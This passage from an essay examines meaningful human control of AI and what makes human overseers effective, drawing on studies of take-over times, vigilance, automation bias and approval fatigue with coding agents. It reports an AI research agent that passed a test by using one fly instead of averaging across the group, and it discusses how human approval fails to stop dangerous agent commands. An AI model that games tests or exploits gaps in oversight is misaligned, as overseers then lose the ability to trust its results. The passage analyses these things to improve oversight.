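| Moral operating domain | Designers state where the system ought to operate, as well as where it can, and keep it within those limits | Nobody asks whether a program ought to judge applicants by their facial expressions |
| Compatible representations | People and machine have matching pictures of the task and of each other's limits | The driver believes that the car has control, while the car's software treats him as having it |
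| Ability and authority | Those who are responsible can influence the system and bring it back within its domain | The car alerts the driver at the last second |
| Links to human decisions | People know their responsibility when they decide, and others can find the decisions behind any outcome | Nobody can find out who set the pass mark that excluded an applicant |

The third property draws on work by Flemisch and colleagues, who hold that responsibility should not exceed authority and authority should not exceed ability. A driver who has the final say over a fully autonomous car, but has lost track of the road or forgotten how to drive, has more authority than ability. If the law then holds her responsible for a crash, she is in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a machine she could not control.

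The moral operating domain is the hardest property to enforce. Engineers can program a drone to stay out of a certain area, but the boundary between fair and unfair hiring is less clear, and people disagree about where to draw it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues conclude that humans, not the AI, should decide when to depart from the domain. They also admit that their fourth property may be stricter than the original tracing condition because it requires inspectable records. They developed their list of properties through structured discussion, so the properties are best treated as proposals for others to test.

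### A landmine and a storm barrier

An anti-personnel mine easily meets the tracing condition, because the officer who laid it knows what it does and knows that people will blame him for it. It fails the tracking condition, because once it is in the ground, a change in anyone's reasons has no effect on it. It responds to pressure, so it explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier, and it may do so years after the war has ended.

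Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give an example that makes this verdict less secure. A commander who wants an unlawful attack knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They hold that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to his reasons, even though those reasons are bad. By the same argument, a mine tracks the reasons of an officer who wants to kill anyone who crosses the field.

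I think the answer has to involve time. The officer's reasons explain why the mine was laid, but if he later changes his mind, it stays armed until someone digs it up. Control over a minefield therefore depends on the system around it, including accurate maps, fences and a team that can clear it. An army with all these can respond to a ceasefire, but the mines still cannot respond to a child who climbs the fence.

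A hypothetical storm barrier closes when a surge threatens the town, opens for ships, and has always done both correctly. Its designers sealed the controls and have since died, and nobody alive can stop it. The tracing condition, read literally, might still hold, because it requires one suitable person in the history of the design or in the use of the system. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that there must always be people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, a requirement the dead designers cannot meet. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require ability and authority, which rules out the barrier more directly.

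Suppose the townspeople decide that they want the barrier open, but it stays closed. If their decision is a relevant reason, the barrier is not tracking all the relevant reasons. If their decision is not a relevant reason, the barrier may serve them well, but they do not control it. This is a problem for the argument that people don't need a way to stop the barrier because a machine that tracked every relevant reason would stop as soon as there was good reason to.

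### Whose reasons, and which kind

The definition of tracking requires only that the reasons a system responds to belong to humans, who may be designers or legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think, for example, that an automated car should follow the traffic rules whatever its driver prefers. This is sensible for traffic, but the definition also allows a system to be under meaningful human control without being under its principal's control. An AI agent that tracks its supplier's reasons and disregards its user's could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions.

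Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that tracking must concern normative reasons, which really count in favour of acting, rather than motivating reasons, which move a person to act. A driver who swerves because she mistakes a plastic bag for a dog has a motivating reason to swerve but no normative one. The argument rests on theories of responsibility, which also concern normative reasons. An addict, for example, has motivating reasons for taking a drug but has lost the ability to act on the good reasons for stopping.

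As a result, when a commander orders an unlawful attack, his weapon no longer meets the tracking condition, because it responds to his motives but not to what he ought to do. He is still clearly responsible for the attack, which suggests that responsibility depends mostly on tracing.

Kozlovski objects that a system tracking only normative reasons would sometimes overrule people when it shouldn't. His example is a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One solution he considers is using the moral operating domain to keep the car from evaluating passengers' choice of destination. Another reply is that a person's right to decide where he goes is itself a normative reason. This seems correct to me, but it brings many motivating reasons back in, since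 the car then has to respond to what people want because they want it.

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often do not settle what to do. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better and that they are not equally good. The same can happen when a doctor has one organ and must choose between two patients. A system could assign a number to each reason and add them up, but there might be no common unit for measuring them. Tracking reasons cannot select an option in such cases, so a person has to choose, either at the time or by setting a rule in advance.

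### Roles

It can also be unclear whose normative reasons a system tracks. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If preventing an accident is a reason for the operator, it is equally a reason for the designer and for a stranger. Veluwenkamp pointed out that knowing a car tracks this reason is therefore not enough to determine which of them is responsible for the car.

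Baum and colleagues reply that a person's role determines which reasons are theirs. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles her correspondence. The agent declines meetings, each time for a good local reason, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who need supervision. Because she is their supervisor, she has a reason to object that a stranger lacks. Even if the duty to help students ultimately rests on reasons that everyone shares, her position brings it into the written agenda she gives the agent.

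This works well when one person delegates work to one agent, and Baum and colleagues accept that it restricts the account to cases with a principal in a definite role. It is less helpful for a driverless fleet, where the engineer, the operator and the passenger all have roles that give them a reason to want a safe journey. Veluwenkamp preferred to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to judge whether the system responds to the right reasons. That seems a better way to use the two conditions, and it works whichever moral theory is true.

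### Too many meanings

Critics also say the term has too many meanings. Kozlovski cites Robbins and Davidovic among those who show that it remains vague and contested in legal debate. Liu and Xu report that the term has no universally accepted definition, that different parties use different words to stress their own priorities, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. Robbins examines "meaningful", "human" and "control" separately, and each leaves room for disagreement.

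The complaint is fair when "meaningful human control" is used as a slogan, because almost everyone can support it if nobody has to say what it excludes. The tracking and tracing conditions give the phrase a definite structure, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that applying them depends on which reasons are relevant, whose reasons they are, and how reliably the system must respond to them. Until someone settles these three points for a particular system, the claim that it is under meaningful human control has little content. A manufacturer who makes the claim should be able to specify all three and name a person who satisfies the tracing condition.

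### Responsibility gaps and control gaps

Some philosophers, including Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, doubt that responsibility gaps are the real problem and prefer to speak of control gaps. A system has a control gap if it is riskier than morally acceptable. Baum and colleagues adopt this view and describe the task as building systems with an acceptable level of risk instead of finding someone to blame for harm.

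A case that Kozlovski discusses shows the difference. Herbert, who makes a company's hiring decisions, rejects an applicant called April on the recommendation of an accredited program. The program is biased against Black women, but it gives no explanations and Herbert has good grounds for trusting it. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not directly responsible for the discrimination. Philosophers can disagree about whether the developers, the accrediting body or nobody is responsible, but the control gap exists regardless, because the program was recommending rejections for a reason that should not have counted.

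The newer term also covers cases where blame is easy to assign. A company could write a contract in which one director, fully informed about the program, accepts all responsibility for its mistakes. That might close the responsibility gap, but April would still not get a fair hearing. A complete account needs both ideas, since people affected by a machine want it to treat them properly and want someone to answer to them when it does not. If they could have only one, most would presumably choose proper treatment.

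## What an overseer needs in order to be effective

A biased hiring program turned April down, and Herbert reviewed its recommendation and accepted it. April would have had a fairer hearing if someone had spotted the bias and had been able and willing to overrule the program. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that just including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful outcomes.

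Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what else has to be true of the person. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what to do and when.
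- Self-control: she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due weight.

These four conditions overlap with the four links of standby control (noticing, judging, acting in time, and the system carrying out the command), which together determine how likely a person is to correct a failure. The conditions describe the person and her position, so they help explain why a link is weak. For example, an owner who misses a wrong payment may lack information, be half asleep or not care, and each problem needs a different remedy.

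Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague, because an overseer in a factory and one in an admissions office need different amounts of power and knowledge. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They don't include competence among their four conditions because they see it as a way to make those conditions easier to meet.

### Causal power

Suppose an engineer sees a factory robot swinging towards a colleague. She knows that the red button should stop it and presses it at once, but a wire behind the button has come loose. She lacks only the causal power to stop the robot. Sterz and colleagues call an option like this a "pseudo-option", and they also apply the term to objections that an organisation ignores by default. How much power an overseer needs depends on the task. The robot needs a working stop button, but someone overseeing a program that scores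 university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a score and report the problem.

An overseer also needs enough time to use a working control. Researchers have measured the time needed most thoroughly for drivers taking back control of a self-driving car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies containing 520 average times, measured from the warning, or from the critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports an overall mean of 2.72 seconds for a set of 520 cases, with study averages between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds.

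What the driver was doing beforehand makes a large difference, and so does the warning. These are some of the average differences that Zhang and colleagues found within studies:

| Circumstance | Change in mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 s slower |
| Looking at something else with hands free | 0.29 s slower |
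| Taking over for the second time in the experiment | 1.00 s faster |
| Warning by sound instead of by sight alone (few studies) | 1.41 s faster |

The mean takeover time is a poor guide to whether a particular driver could take over in time. Drivers take longer when they have more time, averaging 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones, so the figures partly measure how quickly people choose to act. Nearly all the studies used simulators. Participants were also faster on a second attempt, which suggests that an ordinary driver, who may not have had to take over for months, would be slower than a practised participant.

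Collisions depend on the drivers who react most slowly, and average reaction times are little help in predicting how someone who has fallen asleep will respond. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much warning is safe. Quick reactions can also be unsafe, since some studies found that drivers with little time braked or steered dangerously hard.

Liang and colleagues found that researchers recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds of warning, depending on the situation. A common choice is 7 seconds, although drivers in one study still poorly understood the road situation after that long. Drivers may mistake much earlier warnings for false alarms and ignore them.

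### Epistemic access

Suppose a nurse monitoring an infusion pump is alert, wants to protect her patient and has a working stop key. The display shows the rate she set, but someone has hung a bag with ten times the usual concentration. She lacks only epistemic access, because nothing on the display indicates the error or would lead her to stop the pump.

Automation can reduce an overseer's understanding of a system even when good displays make the information available. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of how this happens in industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. She therefore takes over mainly when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than routine running. But she has had little practice, because the machine normally runs the process, and she may not know how it reached its present state.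 Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this in 1995. They asked people to make navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, at five levels of automation from none to full, and then made the system fail. People who had relied on the system took longer to decide than people who had worked without it. Participants under full automation had noticed individual facts about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant, and this loss of understanding was smaller at intermediate levels.

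Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, is a different problem because it can affect someone who has all the relevant facts. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time even though they had access to information that would have revealed the problem. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to attend to other things when a system nearly always works. If this inattention has no bad consequences for a while, people may develop what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

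Qazi and colleagues looked for the same effect with a language model in a 2025 experiment. They asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all recently trained in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the suggestions for three of the cases contained planted errors. These doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against about 85 per cent for those who saw only correct suggestions. The study is small, it used written cases instead of patients, and the model, GPT-4o, is now two years old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this might leave doctors less prepared for the ones that remain.

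An overseer who sees the machine's output first may then notice mainly the facts that support it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who is shown a high predicted risk of reoffending. Asking overseers to form their own opinion first seems to reduce this effect, but they like the system less and have to do some of the work that it was supposed to save them.

Thinking first helps only if the overseer can still do the task. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests this ability can fade quite fast. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the system in the three months before it was introduced and in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent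 of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A drop of six percentage points is large, but the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and other things, such as the mix of patients or the workload, may have changed between the two periods. If AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they may have searched less carefully because they had come to expect help. In either case, practising without the system, as pilots already do, would be a sensible precaution. The study did not test how well doctors catch the AI's mistakes, but a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided is presumably less likely to notice one that the AI has missed.

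### Self-control

An overseer may see the hazard, know which button to press and want to press it, but freeze in panic. She then lacks self-control, though the other three conditions hold. Inattention can undermine more than one condition. Sterz and colleagues describe a job overseeing autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person cannot keep her mind from wandering. She soon loses track of the road too, so she lacks both self-control and epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues understand self-control as guidance control, the kind that Fischer's learner driver has over her own turn. They count a reflex, such as slamming a stop button just before a robot hits someone, as self-controlled.

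Experiments on monotonous monitoring began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. Mackworth, whose results appeared in 1948, had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, and press a key whenever it made a double step. There were 12 double steps in each half-hour of a two-hour session. Participants missed about 16 per cent of them in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, after which the rate rose only slightly.

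Since then, many experiments have found a similar decline, often beginning well within the first half-hour. Researchers used to attribute it to boredom and low arousal. In a 2008 review, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued instead that keeping watch is hard, stressful mental work. On this view, an overseer is working hard even when nothing happens, so telling her to concentrate harder would not help much.

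It is unclear how well these numbers predict performance in real jobs. A driver might do better, because a double step has no meaning and missing one does no harm. But a driver might also do worse, because a good automated car fails far less often than 24 times an hour, the rate of double steps in the test, and people tend to miss rare events more often than common ones.

Employers can respond by changing the job. Sterz and colleagues recommend variety, some autonomy and feedback on how the work is going. They also note that people in badly designed jobs sometimes override a machine's output just to feel needed. These overrides are failures of oversight, but they would appear as activity in a count of interventions. Shorter shifts would also help. Some cars require drivers to touch the wheel periodically to show they are paying attention.

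The Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues lists all four conditions in its overall summary, but its summary of a talk by Langer and Sterz omits self-control. The longer list seems better, because an employer who reads only the shorter one might install good screens and a working button and hire a well-meaning person, but then put her on a ten-hour night shift, where fatigue could weaken her self-control.

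### Fitting intentions

The official who would never halt the benefits system, for fear of embarrassing his minister, lacks only fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine an overseer with much worse motives, a racist who oversees a university admissions program and uses his power to mark down applicants of colour whom the program ranked highly.

More often, the job itself creates the conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the program that ranks them. If correcting the unfairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper, she cannot fully do both. Accountability can create a similar conflict, because someone who must write a report each time she overrules the system has a reason to let its outputs through.

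The best evidence on overseers who gain from approving comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to be audited, and each normally chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the fall in false reports cannot all be attributed to who paid the auditors.

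Outside an experiment, a bad motive is hard to tell from a lack of time. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had turned down more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software that flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, so its doctors may have had a reason to agree with the software. But if the figure is right, even a doctor determined to protect patients could not have examined a claim in that time.

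### Telling good from bad, and being ready to object

An overseer who lets too many errors through may be unable to see them, or may see them but be reluctant to object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to distinguish these explanations. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell bad outputs from good ones. Response bias is how strong the evidence of an error must seem to her before she reports it.

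Both can be calculated from two rates. H is the share of bad outputs that she rejects, and F is the share of good outputs that she rejects by mistake. The function z turns each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means that she needs more evidence before she objects. The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for good and bad outputs. Suppose three bookkeepers check the payments of the same AI agent, with these invented results:

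| Bookkeeper | Wrong payments stopped | Good payments stopped | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cleo | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

Ben stops fewer wrong payments than Cleo, but he is much better at recognising them. Training or a clearer screen might help Cleo. Ben can already tell wrong payments from correct ones as well as Ada can, so his employer should find out why he is reluctant to object.

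His reluctance may even be reasonable. If 10 payments in 1,000 are wrong, Ada misses one or two of them and blocks about 158 good ones. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the firm would be better off without her. With equal costs, the theory puts the best value of c at ln(990/10)/d′, or about 2.3. At that value, Ada would stop only one wrong payment in ten and hardly ever block a good one. Her present policy is best if missing a wrong payment costs 99 times as much as blocking a good one.

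The calculation suggests that people who oversee reliable machines will rarely object, even if they are sensible and attentive. An organisation that wants more objections can reduce the harm a mistaken one does, for instance by letting the bookkeeper hold a payment for a quick second look instead of cancelling it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish detecting errors from "synergy", where the person also trusts correct outputs and the pair can do better than either alone. Ada detects errors very well, but she falls far short of synergy when a mistaken objection does as much harm as a missed error.

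The same distinction has helped to explain Mackworth's results. People may miss more signals over time because they see them less well or because they become less willing to report them. In a 2021 paper, McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last parts of a watching task done by 99 young adults. They reported evidence for both explanations and for a third, that people sometimes stop paying attention altogether, which a brighter display would do little to prevent.

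Unfairness is harder to study this way because someone first has to decide which outputs are unfair, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker acknowledge. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, dealt with this by teaching participants a rule for who deserved a pay rise. Participants then saw many decisions, supposedly made by a panel of supervisors, and flagged those that might be biased. Whether a decision denied or granted a rise had only a small effect on sensitivity but a large effect on response bias. Participants' expectations about who typically faces discrimination also affected their response bias. The decisions were presented as human ones, but if people judge AI decisions the same way, overseers may be too reluctant to question a program that favours someone unfairly.

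How the data are collected also matters. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) deals with people who receive a machine's recommendation, and it counts only cases where the person's first decision differed from that recommendation. This restriction is useful because someone who agrees with the machine from the start reveals nothing about how she handles its errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies signal detection theory to language models that oversee other systems. It examines whether an elaborate record of a system's steps makes flawed work harder to recognise or simply makes the overseer more suspicious, a question also worth asking about human overseers.

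### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat at the wheel to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to prevent the car from braking for false alarms. The car sounded a warning and began to slow down with 0.2 seconds left.

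The operator had causal power in one respect, since the steering wheel and brake worked and investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But she had this power only if she was already watching the road. No driver in the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected could have used a warning that came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving.

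The operator had only partial epistemic access. She could have seen Herzberg by looking up, but she received no indication that the software had been changing its classification of Herzberg for more than four seconds. An operator who knew this might have braked before identifying the object herself.

Self-control and intentions are harder to separate. The operator spent about a third of the trip looking down, and investigators found that her phone was streaming a television programme. Her defence maintained that she was only listening to it. Uber's rules forbade using a phone while driving. If she chose to watch, she had self-control but lacked fitting intentions, at least for those moments. But she was alone at night on a route she knew well, in a car that usually needed no intervention, and the vigilance experiments predict that attention will fail in such conditions. Sterz and colleagues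 say that learned carelessness may be a problem of self-control or of intentions.

Uber had more influence over this than the operator did. Some months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

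### Blame and effectiveness

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible exactly when she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They conclude that an overseer is effective exactly when she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If they are right, an organisation cannot make someone responsible for a risk she had no power to reduce.

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes cases in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall from which they did not recover. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, although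 years of automated flying had left pilots with little practice in flying manually at high altitude.

The claim by Sterz and colleagues concerns who is responsible, not whom people blame, so these cases do not refute it. The claim helps explain what is wrong with a moral crumple zone, since the person who takes the blame does not meet the conditions for deserving it. Several people can also be responsible at once on their account, so blaming the Tempe operator does not excuse the managers who could have put a second person in the car.

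The operator is more of a problem for the claim itself. While she was looking down, she did not know that Herzberg was there. If epistemic access means actual knowledge, she lacked it then and was not responsible, which few people would accept. The natural reply is that her responsibility, like the drunk driver's, traces back to an earlier choice, here her decision to look away. But then she can be responsible for a crash she could no longer prevent. If epistemic access means only that she could have known by looking up, she was responsible throughout, and her intentions must explain her failure. The formula then still holds, but it would count every lapse of a tired and conscientious person as a failure of intention unless her self-control had also gone.

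Blaming an overseer for a mistake and relying on her for safety may also require different amounts of the same thing, such as knowledge. A bookkeeper who stops half the wrong payments may know enough for her employer to blame her when she approves an obvious fraud, but she may not reduce the risk enough for the firm to rely on her. Sterz and colleagues say that how much is enough depends on the context, but the thresholds for blame and safety can differ even in the same context.

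In the other direction, moral responsibility seems to require something beyond the four conditions, such as maturity or a fair assignment of the task. A farmer's ten-year-old son might meet all four by watching a grain conveyor carefully, understanding the danger and reliably pressing the stop button. If he failed once and someone was hurt, most people would still hold the farmer responsible rather than the boy. The formula is therefore safer to use as a check than as an equivalence. An organisation that intends to hold an overseer responsible should first show that she had the power, knowledge and self-control to do the job.

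### What laboratory fieldwork adds

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data and Society, Passi and Singh give another list of four requirements, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose staff test how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. They hold that effective oversight needs adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails.

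In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

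The case shows why Passi and Singh divide epistemic access into two parts. The researchers knew how to analyse such data, but they also needed to see the agent's steps, which its output did not reveal. Even full records help only if someone can read them. In another study they describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Passi and Singh recommend showing the few signs that would let a person recognise a failure in time. For example, one researcher in the laboratory checked a plot of a fly's left and right legs, which should move in opposite phase when it walks.

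They also divide causal power into control and intervention. Control includes limits that the user sets before the agent starts, such as which files it may open, while intervention means pausing the agent, redirecting it or undoing its work. They think intervention depends on the other three components, and that companies too often begin with it because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. All of this fits under the first two conditions of Sterz and colleagues, but their broader terms make it easier to overlook.

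Self-control and fitting intentions have no counterpart among the four components. Passi and Singh address some of the same problems by asking employers to give overseers time, training and authority. This makes the organisation responsible instead of the individual, which is a good corrective to blaming the operator. It can still miss an overseer who has everything she needs but gains from approving. Such a person was unlikely to be found in the laboratory, where the staff's job was to find the agents' mistakes. Someone who only needed a result by the end of the day would have had less reason to examine an answer that had already passed.

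## Approvals, vetoes and what silence means

The simplest way to keep a person in control of an AI agent is to make the agent ask and wait for her approval before it takes an action such as paying a bill or deleting a file. Her answer leaves a record, so this method appeals to organisations that have to prove a human was in charge. But the record is strong evidence of control only if she would probably have rejected a bad action.

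### Three possible answers

When the owner of the small firm approves a transfer that her agent has prepared, she gives the agent permission. Her approval is also some evidence that the payment is correct, unless she would have approved a wrong payment just as readily. In that case, the firm would have paid the same bills without her review.

A refusal shows a little more than an approval. If an owner refuses a payment and the money stays in her account, she has used her power to refuse and the agent has obeyed. But she may have refused only because she wanted to pay another way, and an owner who refuses everything is checking no more than one who approves everything.

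If she doesn't answer, her silence counts as a no at level 5 and as a yes at level 6. Neither outcome shows what she thought. She may have read the notice and agreed, or she may have been on a plane and not seen it.

### When silence is consent

Political philosophers have a similar problem with citizens, most of whom have never said that they agree to obey their government. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, approaches it through a board meeting. The chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, that attendance is mandatory, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. Simmons holds that the members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye", provided that five conditions hold:

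1. The occasion clearly calls for consent, and the person is awake and aware of this.
2. She has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and she knows how to do it.
3. She knows when the period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

A chairman would violate the fourth condition if he accepted objections only from members who could do a perfect back handspring, and the fifth if he had objectors dismissed and imprisoned. He would violate neither if members were merely nervous about speaking to him.

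A veto window can meet all five conditions. If the owner reads the notice, sees that the transfer will go out at three o'clock, has a cancel button beside it and risks no more than a late fee by pressing it, her silence is consent. If she is on a plane and hasn't seen the notice, her silence isn't consent, because she doesn't know she was asked. The one-hour window usually starts when the agent sends the notice. Starting it when she opens the notice would fix this, but the bills for any notices she didn't open would go unpaid.

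The other conditions are also easy to break by accident. An hour is plenty of time to check one transfer, but if forty notices arrive together, she has 90 seconds for each. A cancel button that exists only on her office computer is no use at home. If cancelling one transfer also froze the staff's wages, she might let a doubtful payment through to avoid that, so the agent could not treat her silence as agreement.

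The risk of objecting also depends on who objects. *Silence and Objecting* (2018) argues that objecting is often an option only for some people, and that a person's social status can affect her duty to object. A junior bookkeeper who oversees the director's favourite software may keep quiet about a strange payment because she fears for her job, and her employer would be wrong to count her silence as approval.

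Simmons insists that tacit consent must be deliberate, and calls it absurd that anyone could give binding consent without meaning to. He was criticizing John Locke, who thought that people consent to a government by owning land in its territory or just by travelling on its roads. A supplier makes Locke's mistake if its terms treat continued use of an agent as approval of whatever the agent does. Leaving the agent switched on may suggest that the owner would have said yes if asked, but Simmons distinguishes acts that suggest this from acts that give consent. An agent that relies on such a suggestion is predicting the owner's answer, and even an accurate prediction doesn't give it permission.

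Joseph Raz thought that requiring an intention to take on an obligation was too demanding. On his definition, set out in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, an omission is consent if the person believes that it will change another's rights or duties, that it will do so because she believes this, and that observers will understand it this way. The owner who knowingly lets the hour run out therefore consents on Raz's account, even if she only wanted to finish her lunch. Both accounts give the same result for the owner on the plane.

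Consent is different from control. An owner who sees the notice, trusts the agent and does nothing has consented to the payment, even if the payee is wrong. She can't complain that the agent acted without permission, but her silence doesn't show that she would have caught the mistake. An owner can also have control without binding consent. Simmons writes in his encyclopedia entry *Consent* (1998) that consent binds only if its content is acceptable, so an owner who carefully checks and approves a bribe controls a payment she had no right to authorise.

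Some designs let an agent keep working without treating the user's silence as approval. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a separate store until the user commits them. The agent keeps working with the changed versions, and if the user never responds, her original files stay as they were. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage, and the filesystem held the changes from the other 3 for the user to review. This only works for changes that can wait. Reading a password can't be undone, so the filesystem requires the user's permission before an agent can access sensitive files. Holding a payment in the store would leave the bill unpaid, so the owner of the payment agent would be back at level 5.

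### What people approve

Zhong and colleagues also analysed 290 public reports of agents that had misused files or could have done so. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. People mostly publish such reports when something has gone wrong, so the figures can't show how often approval fails. Measuring that requires planting a dangerous request and counting how many users approve it.

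Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, announced in August 2026 that its coding agent would stop asking most users to approve each action (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Instead, a classifier would check the actions, sorting them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. According to the company, users had been approving 97 per cent of permission prompts, which concern a single action, but rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that the agent showed them.

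The first figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. The second shows that users will refuse when they have an opinion about what they are reading. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer another way of doing the job, and recognising a dangerous command takes a different skill.

In the test, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

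The decline looks like approval fatigue, the loss of scrutiny that comes with answering many requests for permission. But it might partly have another cause, since Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, and testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The larger reasons for caution are that Anthropic sells the product and was justifying a change to it, and that the testers worked in an artificial environment, on code that was not theirs, where a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Developers protecting their own files might read more carefully, though they might also be in more of a hurry. I would not rely on the exact figure of 13.6 per cent, but the gap between it and 89 per cent is so large that more careful developers would probably only narrow it.

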